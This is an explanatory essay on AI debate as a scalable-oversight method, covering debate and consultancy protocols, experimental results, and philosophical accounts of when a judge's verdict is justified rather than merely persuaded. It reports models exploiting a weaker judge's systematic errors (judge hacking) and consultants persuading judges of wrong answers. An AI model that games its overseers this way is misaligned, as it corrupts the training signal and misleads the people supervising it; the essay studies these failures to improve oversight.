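# Whether persuasive arguments can justify a judge's conclusion in AI debate

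## How an AI debate works and what its judge decides

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which one wins. The judge can be a person or another AI model, and is usually less capable or less informed than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers now study it as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided.

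Developers can use the judge's decision as a reward when they train the debaters, so it affects more than the question being debated. It therefore matters whether the arguments gave the judge good reason for the decision, or whether the judge would have decided the same way without hearing any arguments.

### Why a weaker judge decides

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the predictions serve as the reward for further training. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if people cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains models to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful.

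Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognise and reward one. The hardest cases are answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism may itself be mistaken, and the person may be unable to tell. Debate continues this exchange, with the systems criticising each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

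A weaker AI model has the same trouble when it judges in the person's place. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model providing the reward. When no opponent criticised its solutions, the trained model kept earning higher rewards after its accuracy had begun to fall. It had learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which researchers call judge hacking. A stronger judge would help for a while, but someone eventually has to supervise the strongest system, and no stronger one exists to judge it.

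### The 2018 protocol

In an AI debate, two agents receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reviews the question, answers and statements and names a winner, following a simple instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training rewards each agent for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues queried the judge eight times on each exchange and set each agent's reward to its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes favour the agent that wrote the solution, that agent earns 0.75 and its critic earns 0.25.

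The 2018 paper gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's own confidence does not end it, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three.

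Most of what one could say about the two places never comes up. Nobody mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. Every possible point, with every possible reply to it, forms a tree far too large to show a person, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot evaluate a professional's opening move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals, and the result is some evidence about the moves that led to it. The comparison depends on both players being strong. (With ideal players, results from complexity theory back it up: a limited judge can then settle questions much harder than any it could check alone.)

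After training, the system can answer without a debate. The judge's verdicts still affect later users, because training on those verdicts shaped how the system answers.

All this assumes that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, there is hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei treat the assumption as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

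Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Two debaters, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to announce a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate. The lies that worked were mostly eights and nines, so the liar benefited from particular weaknesses in the judge. Neither debater could fake a pixel, but in a debate in words most statements could be false, and the judge has to decide which to believe.

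### Variants of debate, and consultancy

Later experiments change the protocol, including the order of speaking, in ways that affect how to read their results. In simultaneous debate, both agents write their statements for a round knowing only the earlier rounds, while in sequential debate the second speaker also sees what the first has just said. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between the two, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a significant bias towards the second speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous turns to avoid that bias, which seems prudent while the evidence conflicts.

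Debate designs also differ in who picks the sides. In the 2018 design, each agent chooses its own answer, which the design's inventors considered an advantage because no agent is forced to lie. Most experimenters instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, to test whether arguing for the truth is an advantage. The debater assigned the correct answer may not believe it. In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in the 2024 study, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway, and its opponent defends the other.

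Some protocols give the two agents different jobs. In the proposer-critic debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The 2026 training study also pairs a solver with a critic, but its critic's reward rises with how often the judge rejects the solution. In these protocols, the judge decides whether one answer is right rather than choosing between two. The training study's judge rules only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning should win.

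Experimenters also need a gap between debaters and judge, and the easiest way to create one is to withhold information from the judge. Michael and colleagues asked questions about short stories that the debaters could read, while the judge saw only brief quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. This information asymmetry stands in for the gap in ability that worries people about advanced AI. Irving and colleagues describe the substitution as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

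Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single AI or human expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for a false answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one expert that the judge cannot trust tries to win approval. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

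In open consultancy the AI picks its own side, which changes what a judge's accuracy means. A judge who agrees with whatever the consultant argues is right 50% of the time in ordinary consultancy. In the 2024 study, the consultant model chose the correct answer on 84% of the text-only questions where judge and consultant had the same information, so the same judge would be right on 84% of those questions without weighing any arguments. The actual judges came close to this. Kenton and colleagues found that consultants who had chosen the wrong answer convinced the judge about as well as those who had chosen the right one.

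### Persuaded, correct, justified

A judge who always agrees with the consultant has been persuaded and is often correct, but it is not obvious that they have good grounds for any of their conclusions. Being persuaded, being correct and having good grounds are separate outcomes, and the vacation debate can provide an example of each.

Suppose the judge starts to favor Bali on hearing its name, because it sounds warm. Bob has persuaded the judge, but so far he has only changed the judge's belief.

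Suppose Bali is the better choice, and another judge picks it without listening to either agent, having liked the idea of Bali since childhood. The verdict is correct, but the judge has no justification for it, meaning no good grounds for believing it. Liking Bali is not a reason to think it the better choice, and the judge took no reasons from the debate.

A third judge leaves in three weeks, applied for a passport yesterday, and knows that the ordinary service takes six weeks. When Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time, this judge can confirm the problem without relying on her, and so has good grounds for ruling out Bali. If Bob never thinks of expedited service, which could deliver the passport in time, the judge's verdict for Alaska will be justified but wrong.

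Experiments measure persuasion and correctness fairly easily. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of sides because some answers are easier to defend. Unlike judge accuracy, win rate can be computed without knowing the right answers. Michael and colleagues had judges report probabilities and scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before the penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who reaches 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.32. This rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe, but two judges who report the same 80% get the same score even if one followed the evidence and the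 other relied on a hunch.

The judge's grounds are harder to observe. Elasky and colleagues get closer to observing them by reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks a critic's objection or accepts it on the critic's word. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a more demanding hope, that whenever people rely on an answer, their reliance traces back to a setting in which a person fully understood why the answer was correct, without deferring much to the model.

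A judge can reach the correct verdict because of an opinion held before the debate, which makes it harder for experimenters to measure the debate's effect. If sixty out of a hundred judges favor the correct answer beforehand and all hundred ignore the debate, a researcher who sees only the final verdicts might credit the debate with their 60% accuracy. Experimenters have several ways to guard against this. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with judges who answered the question directly. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's opinion before the debate began. Michael and colleagues used questions about fictional stories, on which almost nobody could have a prior opinion, and in 91% of their debates the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%.

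Some of those sixty judges may have had excellent reasons for leaning toward the correct answer. They would then be justified as well as correct, but not because of the debate.

### Prior belief and the likelihood ratio

To separate what the judge brought from what the debate added, it helps to have a rule for how much a piece of evidence should move a belief. Bayes' rule is the standard one. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, give it in a form that compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of evidence e:

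P(H₁)/P(H₂) × P(e | H₁)/P(e | H₂) = P(H₁ | e)/P(H₂ | e)

The first fraction is the prior odds, how much more probable the judge thought H₁ was than H₂ before seeing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, how much more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. Their product is the posterior odds, which the judge should hold after seeing the evidence.

A judge in one of the story experiments might give answer A a 20% chance and answer B an 80% chance, so the prior odds for A are 1 to 4. The debater for A then produces a quotation that the software confirms is in the story. The judge estimates that a debater could find such a quotation 60% of the time if A were correct and 10% of the time if B were. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 4 and A now has a 60% chance. The verdict changes from B to A. A ratio between 1 and 4 would have left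 the verdict at B, though the judge should still have become less sure of it. If the debater could have found the quotation just as easily whichever answer was correct, the ratio would be 1 and the odds should not change.

The 60% and the 10% are the judge's own estimates, and the result is only as good as they are. The rule also uses the judge's prior belief, whether or not the judge had reasons for it.

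A second judge, who started at 80% for A, reads the same quotation. This judge's prior odds of 4 to 1 become posterior odds of 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Both judges have updated properly on the same evidence and ruled for A. But the second judge would have ruled for A without the quotation, perhaps on a hunch, while the first ruled for A because of it. A record of the verdicts alone would not show this difference. What must a debate add to a judge's prior belief to justify the verdict?

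## What makes a premise independent of the conclusion

The debate has to add a reason that doesn't just restate the conclusion. Suppose Alice argues for Alaska by telling the judge that Bali would be a disappointment. The judge will probably agree only if they already prefer Alaska, so they learn nothing from the argument. Her argument is question-begging, meaning that it has a premise the judge has no reason to accept without already accepting the conclusion. Her point about the passport is better because it is an independent premise, one for which the judge has grounds that don't rest on the conclusion. The judge can find out when a passport will arrive without first deciding between Alaska and Bali.

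Few debaters would beg the question this openly. In harder cases, the premise is true and well supported, and the conclusion follows from it, yet the argument still seems to give the judge no reason to believe the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether these arguments are flawed and, if so, how.

### Three accounts of begging the question

On the simplest account, an argument begs the question when a premise restates the conclusion. Doulas reports in *Moore's Fourth Condition* that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore called this the "unimportant" sense of begging the question in lecture material from 1938–39. The repetition is usually easy to catch, but different wording can hide it. For example, "The contract is void because it has no legal force" makes the same claim twice, but a judge reading a long transcript could take the second half as a reason for the first.

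On another account, a premise begs the question if the opponent has not granted it. The phrase "begging the question" goes back to a debating game that Aristotle described, in which one player defends a thesis and the other tries to refute it by asking yes-or-no questions. The questioner may not simply ask the defender to concede the point at issue. This test works poorly for AI debate because the opposing debater is rewarded for winning, so it could refuse to grant anything. Agreement on a premise is also weak evidence for it, since both debaters and the judge may share a mistake.

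The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* sets out a better version by Martin Davies. A speaker begs the question against a hearer if the hearer's doubt about the conclusion rationally commits them to background assumptions on which the speaker's evidence no longer supports the premise. On this version, an opponent's stubbornness makes no difference to whether the speaker begs the question.

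*On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) quotes David Sanford's account, in which an argument begs the question for someone who believes a premise only because they already believe the conclusion, or would believe it only if they already believed the conclusion. The same argument can therefore be good for one judge and useless for another. Suppose a debater argues that a defendant is guilty because his alibi witness lied. A judge who has seen phone records that place the witness in another city has a reason to think the witness lied that is independent of whether the defendant is guilty. But the argument begs the question for a judge who thinks the witness lied only because she already believes the defendant is guilty.

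### Evidence that needs the conclusion first

A visitor to a zoo sees animals that look like zebras and concludes that they are zebras. The visitor then infers that they are not mules disguised as zebras. This inference is valid, and the visitor has ordinary evidence for the premise that the animals are zebras. But looking at the animals cannot rule out a disguise designed to fool people who look at them.

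Philosophers call this a failure of transmission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives three conditions for justification to transmit from a premise p to a conclusion q. The person has justification for p, knows that q follows from p, and has at least part of their justification for q because the first two conditions hold. The zoo visitor fails the third condition. They may have a good reason to think the animals are not disguised mules, for instance that painting mules would cost a zoo a lot of money and fool nobody for long. But they had that reason before they looked, and inferring the conclusion from "these are zebras" gives them no further justification for it.

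Crispin Wright's diagnosis starts from the fact that evidence usually supports a claim only given other background information. A boiling kettle is evidence that the liquid inside is at about 100°C only if the liquid is water and the kettle is not on a high mountain. Sometimes this background information includes the argument's own conclusion. The argument then cannot give anyone their first reason to believe that conclusion, because the evidence supports the premise only for people who already have such a reason.

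Wright's twin example shows that the fault lies in the evidence for the premise, not in the premise itself. Someone who knows that Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jocelyn. This inference doesn't justify their conclusion, since Jocelyn would look the same. If they instead check the girl's passport and find Jessica's name in it, the same inference from "she is Jessica" to "she is not Jocelyn" does justify it.

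Suppose a debate is about whether somebody forged Dr Lee's signature on a report. One debater points out that the signature looks exactly like hers, concludes that she signed the report, and infers that nobody forged it. Any competent forgery would also look like her signature, so the resemblance doesn't help the judge decide. An entry made in the laboratory's register when she signed would support the same premise and would help the judge.

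*The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) calls such a background claim an authenticity-condition, meaning that anyone who doubted it could not rationally believe the premise on that evidence alone. When a stranger tells you something, one such condition is that the stranger is not likely to be lying. Marc Alspector-Kelly, whose view the Stanford entry also describes, imagines someone who tries to find out whether an informant is sincere by asking them. Sincere and insincere informants will both answer yes, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. For the same reason, a judge who asks a debater whether it is being honest learns nothing if it says yes.

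### Moore's hands and Pryor's reply

The most disputed example is Moore's 1939 argument against philosophers who doubt that a world exists outside the mind. He held up his hands, said that here were two hands, and concluded that an external world exists. Almost everyone who encounters this argument feels that Moore is cheating.

Wright thinks it fails in the same way as the zebra argument. The experience of seeing a hand supports "here is a hand" only for someone who already has some reason to accept that there is a material world. Someone who had reason to think they were a handless brain in a vat, fed experiences by a computer, should take the same experience as evidence that the computer was producing the illusion of a hand. This threatens to leave everyone without a justification for either belief, because it is hard to see what reason anyone could have for believing in a material world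 except that they see and touch particular things. Wright's solution is that we have a rational right, which he calls entitlement, to accept such very general assumptions by default, without evidence.

James Pryor disagrees in *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, a French translation of a 2004 article. His defence begins by separating two ways in which a belief can depend on a background claim. On a conservative treatment, a person needs a reason to accept the background claim before their evidence counts. On a liberal treatment, they need only lack reasons to reject it. Pryor thinks different cases call for different treatments. If you intend to walk to your parking space and drive home, your intention supports the belief that you will drive home only if you already have reason to think nobody has towed the car. But if you follow a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, the proof gives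 you reason to believe the theorem. You have to understand the proof, but you don't need separate evidence that you understand it.

Pryor is a liberal about perception, a position he calls dogmatism. He holds that Moore's experience gives him immediate justification for believing that he has hands, though further evidence could defeat it, and that Moore's reasoning carries this justification over to the conclusion that the external world exists. The argument fails only to persuade, because someone who doubts the external world has reason to distrust their eyes and so won't accept the premise.

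The main objection to this comes from probability. Pryor himself points out that evidence can support a claim while lowering the probability of something the claim entails. Suppose you think it 80% likely that Clio's pet is a dog, and then learn that it has no hair. The pet is now more likely to be an American Hairless Terrier, which is a breed of dog, but less likely to be a dog at all, because it is also more likely to be a fish or a bird. Pryor doubts that Moore's case is like this one.

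The zebra case is like it, though. Suppose the visitor gives a 90% probability to zebras, 0.1% to disguised mules, and the rest to animals that look nothing like zebras. Seeing zebra-like animals rules out the last group. The probability of zebras rises to about 99.89%, but the probability that the animals are not disguised mules falls very slightly, from 99.9% to about 99.89%, because a disguise also predicts what the visitor sees. Roger White made the corresponding point in 2006 about the argument "I have a hand, so I am not a handless brain in a vat with the illusion of a hand". The vat hypothesis predicts the experience of a hand, so that experience cannot be evidence against it. The objection is weaker against Moore's original conclusion, since the bare claim that there is no material world does not predict that anyone will seem to see a hand.

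Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'* argues that Wright's position has no advantage over dogmatism, and Wright later counted six mostly different ideas that people might mean by transmission (Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, illustrates each). The disagreement matters less than it might seem for a debate judge, who has considered the question being debated and is supposed to be undecided. Pryor defends Moore's argument as able to justify its conclusion for someone who never doubted it, but concedes that it does nothing for someone who does, so the judge needs arguments that can resolve a doubt.

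The two sides still disagree about cases where an opponent says a signature could be forged but offers no evidence that it is. A conservative about signatures would say the judge needed some reason to trust the signature all along, while a liberal would let the judge keep relying on it. If the opponent produces evidence of forgery, such as a page of practice signatures, both would agree that the signature's resemblance to the real one no longer shows that it is genuine. Signatures seem more like the parked car than the proof, especially when one debater has an incentive to use a forged one, so the conservative view seems right here even if Pryor is right about hands.

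### Good reasons that the judge does not use

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2001 that some question-begging arguments are reasonable. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* sets out his case and rejects it. In one example, you believe that Smith is in neither the dining hall nor the library. A friend tells you that Smith is in one or the other, that he is not in the library, and that he must therefore be in the dining hall. You reject the first premise because you reject the conclusion, so the argument begs the question against you by Sanford's definition.

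But your belief that Smith is not in the dining hall comes from unreliable witnesses. You have also forgotten that Smith told you yesterday he would spend the whole day going back and forth between the library and the dining hall. So you have good grounds for your friend's premise that do not depend on the conclusion, and bad grounds for rejecting the conclusion. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that the argument then gives you a reason to accept its conclusion, even if you never use your good grounds.

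*On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* answers that having a reason to believe something is different from being justified in believing it. It draws on William Alston's example of a person who has excellent evidence that a colleague is trying to discredit them, but believes it out of paranoia and would have believed it without the evidence. A simpler example is someone who knows that the sides of their square office are two metres long and works out the floor area by adding two and two. They get the right answer, four square metres, from good measurements, but they are not justified in believing it, because adding the sides is not a way to find an area. If reasons for the conclusion that the listener has but doesn't use could rescue a question-begging argument, they could rescue any fallacy.

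This answer seems right, although Lippert-Rasmussen has a point, since your friend's argument may jog your memory. Once you recall what Smith said and believe the premise for that reason, your belief is justified, but by then the argument no longer begs the question against you. In a debate, the judge may read a decisive quotation in the transcript and never use it, so finding good evidence there doesn't show that the judge based the verdict on it.

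### Four demands on a premise

People who ask for an independent premise may want it to say something different from the conclusion, to be statistically independent of it, to come from someone other than the debater, or to have grounds of its own.

The premise and conclusion must make different claims, because a claim cannot add support to itself. But this is not sufficient. "These are zebras" and "these are not disguised mules" make different claims, and the zebra argument still fails. A stricter rule, that the truth of the premise must not require the truth of the conclusion, would exclude too much. Pryor notes that in every valid deduction the premises can all be true only if the conclusion is, so under this rule nobody could use deduction to justify anything.

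Statistical independence sounds more rigorous, but it is the wrong demand. Two claims P and C are probabilistically independent when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged:

P(C | P) = P(C)

If a premise P is probabilistically independent of a conclusion C, learning P does not change the probability of C, so P is no evidence for C. A judge who insisted on such premises would be asking for irrelevant ones. This would exclude even proofs, although a judge who checks each step of a short proof has excellent grounds for its conclusion. If P entails C and has nonzero probability, then P(C | P) = 1, so the two are independent only if the judge was already certain of C, in which case there was nothing to debate.

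Each premise of a sound argument can be independent of the conclusion on its own, but together the premises must bear on it. For example, if C is the claim that two fair coin tosses match, learning only that the first coin landed heads leaves the probability of C at one half. Learning only that the second landed heads does the same, but learning both makes C certain.

Whether a premise is independent of the conclusion does not depend on whether a debater supplied it. Accepting a premise on a debater's word is risky, but a debater can also give the judge a proof, or a calculation the judge can redo, and then the source does not matter. The judge who infers from the defendant's guilt that the alibi witness lied did not get that premise from a debater, but it still depends on the conclusion.

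That leaves independent grounds, meaning that this judge's support for the premise does not depend on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test for this. You are on a train to Edinburgh and see the station sign for Newcastle, so you know that you are not in Edinburgh yet. Five minutes later the ticket controller tells you that you are not yet in Scotland, which also implies that you are not in Edinburgh. The controller's remark is an independent ground because it would have justified that conclusion by itself if you had slept through Newcastle. For a judge, the test is whether the evidence would still support the premise if their reasons for the conclusion were taken away.

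The test may be slightly too strict. The entry mentions examples, from Wright and from Moretti and Piazza's *When warrant transmits and when it doesn't*, of arguments that seem to strengthen someone's justification for the conclusion, even though their evidence works only for a person who already has some. But the judge must have got that prior justification from somewhere else, so a judge who comes to the debate without it still needs independent grounds.

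### Counting one belief twice

A calculation shows how easily a judge can break this rule without noticing. Take a judge who gives a conclusion C a probability of 0.70. A premise P has probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.2 if C is false. Before any argument, then, the judge should give P a probability of

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The debater for C now asserts P, as it would have done whether or not P was true. The judge reasons that C is probably true, that P is very likely if C is true, and that P can therefore be accepted. Having accepted it, the judge treats P as an established fact and asks how probable C is in the light of it:

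P(C | P) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91

The judge's confidence in C has risen from 0.70 to 0.91 with no new evidence. The judge counted the belief in C twice, first as a reason to accept P and then as the prior belief that P was supposed to strengthen. If the judge had left P at 0.69, confidence in C would have stayed at 0.70, which is the average of C's probability if P is true (about 0.91) and if P is false (about 0.23), weighted by 0.69 and 0.31.

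Now suppose the judge checks P instead, by a method that gives a positive result 95% of the time when P is true and 10% of the time when it is false, whether or not C is true. A positive result has probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865 if C is true, and 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27 if C is false. Bayes' rule gives

P(C | positive) = (0.7 × 0.865) / (0.7 × 0.865 + 0.3 × 0.27) ≈ 0.88.

The two methods leave the judge with nearly the same confidence, and double-counting, which is unjustified, leaves it slightly higher. But double-counting could only have led to 0.91, while a negative result from the check would have lowered the judge's confidence to 0.30.

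The difference is clearer with a second judge, who starts at 0.30. This judge gives P a probability of 0.41 and thinks it is probably false, so the judge rejects P and treats it as established that P is false.

| Starting belief in C | P accepted or rejected because of that belief | Positive check of P | Negative check of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

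Double-counting pushes the judges further apart, each towards the opinion they started with, whereas the check moves them in the same direction because its result has the same likelihood ratio for both. Double-counting errors also build up. If the first judge accepted three premises like P from a debater, each bearing separately on C, and double-counted each time, the judge's confidence would pass 0.99.

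The positive check justifies raising the probability from 0.70 to 0.88, but if the original 0.70 was only a hunch, the final 0.88 is still partly a hunch. The judge also has to run the check fairly. Suppose the judge favors C and so reads unclear results as positive, which lets false premises pass 60% of the time instead of 10%. A positive result then supports a probability of only about 0.76, but a judge unaware of this bias would still report 0.88.

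### Where the grounds stop

If P needs grounds that do not rest on C, one can ask what supports those grounds, and then what supports that support. The chain of reasons either goes on forever, returns to a claim already in it, or stops at a claim with no further reason behind it. None of these looks satisfactory, so the demand for independent grounds can seem impossible to meet.

Foundationalists say that the chain of justification ends in beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs. Pryor's dogmatism is a view of this kind about perception. It implies that a judge who sees a quotation on the screen has justification for believing it is there, without needing an argument that eyesight is reliable. Wright's entitlements also end the chain, but at general assumptions that people may accept by default. Critics of both views object that these stopping points look too convenient,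 and a debater could abuse them by calling a disputed premise obvious.

Coherentists deny that justification has to run in one direction. They think beliefs are justified by belonging to a system in which they support one another, like the entries in a crossword. But *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* remarks that even the hardest coherentist agrees that a circular argument cannot justify a conclusion with no independent line of support, so a judge cannot justify C merely by supporting P with C and then C with P. Crossword entries have independent support because each has its own clue. Similarly, two witnesses whose stories match give a judge good evidence if they have never spoken to each other, because the match would be a strange coincidence if the stories were false, but the match adds no evidence if one witness copied the other.

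The demand for independent grounds requires only that the judge gets from the evidence to P without relying on C. The judge need not defend every belief in turn, or settle whether foundationalists or coherentists are right. The regress becomes pressing if the judge must also be able to prove that each ground is a good one. Pryor denies that justification requires this ability. Wright distinguishes having a warrant for a belief from being in a position to claim one, and thinks arguments with sceptics are about the second. For debate, this distinction suggests that a judge might have good grounds for a verdict even if the developers who train on it are in no position to say so.

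### Premises and conclusions in real disagreements

In the calculation, the judge could check P separately and leave everything else alone. People who disagree in earnest seldom have so tidy a dispute, because they also differ about whom to trust and what matters. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, represent this with a small belief network. Evidence bears on an intermediate belief M, for instance that a source is reliable, and M bears on the conclusion C. Two people agree about how strongly these are connected but start with different degrees of confidence in M. After they have seen the same evidence, the gap between them on C is

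[P(C | M) − P(C | not M)] × (the remaining gap on M).

Suppose C has a probability of 0.9 if the source is reliable (M) and 0.3 if it is not. One person starts out 80% confident in M and another 20%, and both receive evidence that is twice as probable if M is true. They end up 89% and 33% confident in M, and give C probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.50. If the first person had started at 50%, they would have given C a probability of 0.70, and the gap on C would have been 0.20 instead of 0.33. Bringing one person's confidence in M closer to the other's reduces their disagreement about C. Freeborn and colleagues conclude that narrowing the gap on M guarantees a proportional reduction, but the reduction here is not strictly proportional, since halving the starting gap on M removes only two-fifths of the final gap on C.

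In this small network, the same evidence always moves both people in the same direction. Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in 2014 that in larger networks it can move them in opposite directions without either of them reasoning badly. Freeborn and colleagues see something similar in the US Senate hearing of September 2018, where Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of people in a national poll were unsure whom to believe. Days later, 22% were unsure, 73% of Democrats believed Ford, and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Differing background beliefs could explain this, but so could double-counting. Viewers who decide a witness is credible because she confirms what they already believe, and then use her testimony as proof of that belief, will also end up further from people on the other side. We can't tell from the poll results which happened.

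To study what changes minds, the researchers used 3,051 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. One language model read part of each discussion and predicted whether a delta would follow. A separate process, also based on a language model, labelled the rhetorical strategies in each reply. The researchers then tested whether the strategies helped predict deltas beyond the first model's forecast.

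Conceding points was the strongest positive predictor, with a regression coefficient of +0.86, followed by building empathy at +0.39. Challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and deflecting (−0.48) had negative coefficients, as did replies labelled as using logic and evidence (−0.16). In one discussion, the poster argued that a well-paid unpleasant job is better than a badly paid enjoyable one. A reply that began by criticising the poster's cost-benefit analysis failed. A reply that won a delta first agreed that going from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably make a person happier even in a duller job, then argued that extra money matters less after that.

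Freeborn and colleagues think that concessions work by bringing the intermediate beliefs closer together. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it. People checked only some of the strategy labels, and the analysis did not control for the topic, the length of a reply or its place in the discussion. Some replies labeled as using logic and evidence may also have mentioned evidence without using it well, so the small negative coefficient is weak grounds for thinking that evidence backfires.

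A delta also shows only that somebody changed their mind. In the salary discussion, the concession may have helped the poster distinguish the claim that more money makes people happier from the claim that it does so at every level of income. The poster could then think about the second claim without giving up the first, and might have had good grounds for changing their mind about it. But a concession could also persuade by making the speaker seem trustworthy. If a judge trusts a debater more because it was gracious, everything the debater says afterwards will be more persuasive to the judge, which is justified only if gracious debaters are more reliable.

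## When being persuaded counts as evidence

A judge who trusts a debater because it was gracious is relying on a fact about the debater rather than on its arguments. No judge can entirely avoid relying on facts about the debaters. A debate about a long proof or a drug trial has more premises than the judge can check, so the judge must accept some of them because one debater asserted them and the other failed to refute them. That can be a good reason to accept them, but its strength depends on how often false premises would also be asserted and go unrefuted.

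### Taking reasons and taking someone's word

Suppose a debater argues that a footbridge is unsafe because one of its beams is too thin for the load. A judge who knows some engineering can redo the calculation and believe the conclusion for the reason the debater gave. A judge who can't do the calculation may still rely on testimony, which means accepting the claim on the debater's word without checking the reasons for it. The judge's grounds are then only as good as the debater's knowledge and honesty. Most judges will do some of each, perhaps following the arithmetic but trusting the debater about the thickness of the beam.

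Philosophers disagree about how much reason we have, by default, to believe what a stranger says. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to believe it even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. John Hardwig thinks laypeople can get knowledge from experts, but that their trust is blind. Goldman doesn't settle how much default reason there is, because what the hearer learns about the speaker can easily outweigh it. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You may be entitled to believe the descriptions at first, but not after you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

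A default in favour of believing people is no help to the judge of a debate anyway, since the two speakers contradict each other.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman asks how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree and the novice has no reliable opinion on the subject. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

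Goldman thinks it is hard for a novice to be justified directly by an expert's arguments, which would require having good grounds for the premises and seeing that the conclusion follows. Many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that only people with the expertise can tell whether they are true, and a novice is also badly placed to tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But Goldman thinks the novice can be justified indirectly. Suppose one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several points unanswered. The novice can't tell whether any of the answers is correct, but can reasonably take the pattern as a sign that the first expert knows more, has good reasons for the conclusion, and is therefore more likely to be right.

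Goldman is cautious about treating debate performance as evidence of expertise. Quick, smooth replies may suggest mastery, but a well-coached witness can seem better informed than she is. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is harsher. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too, and he suspects that disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies. Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are sensible, but he thinks people can use them only to extend the trust they already have to new sources, so novices who start out trusting the wrong people will end up trusting more of them.

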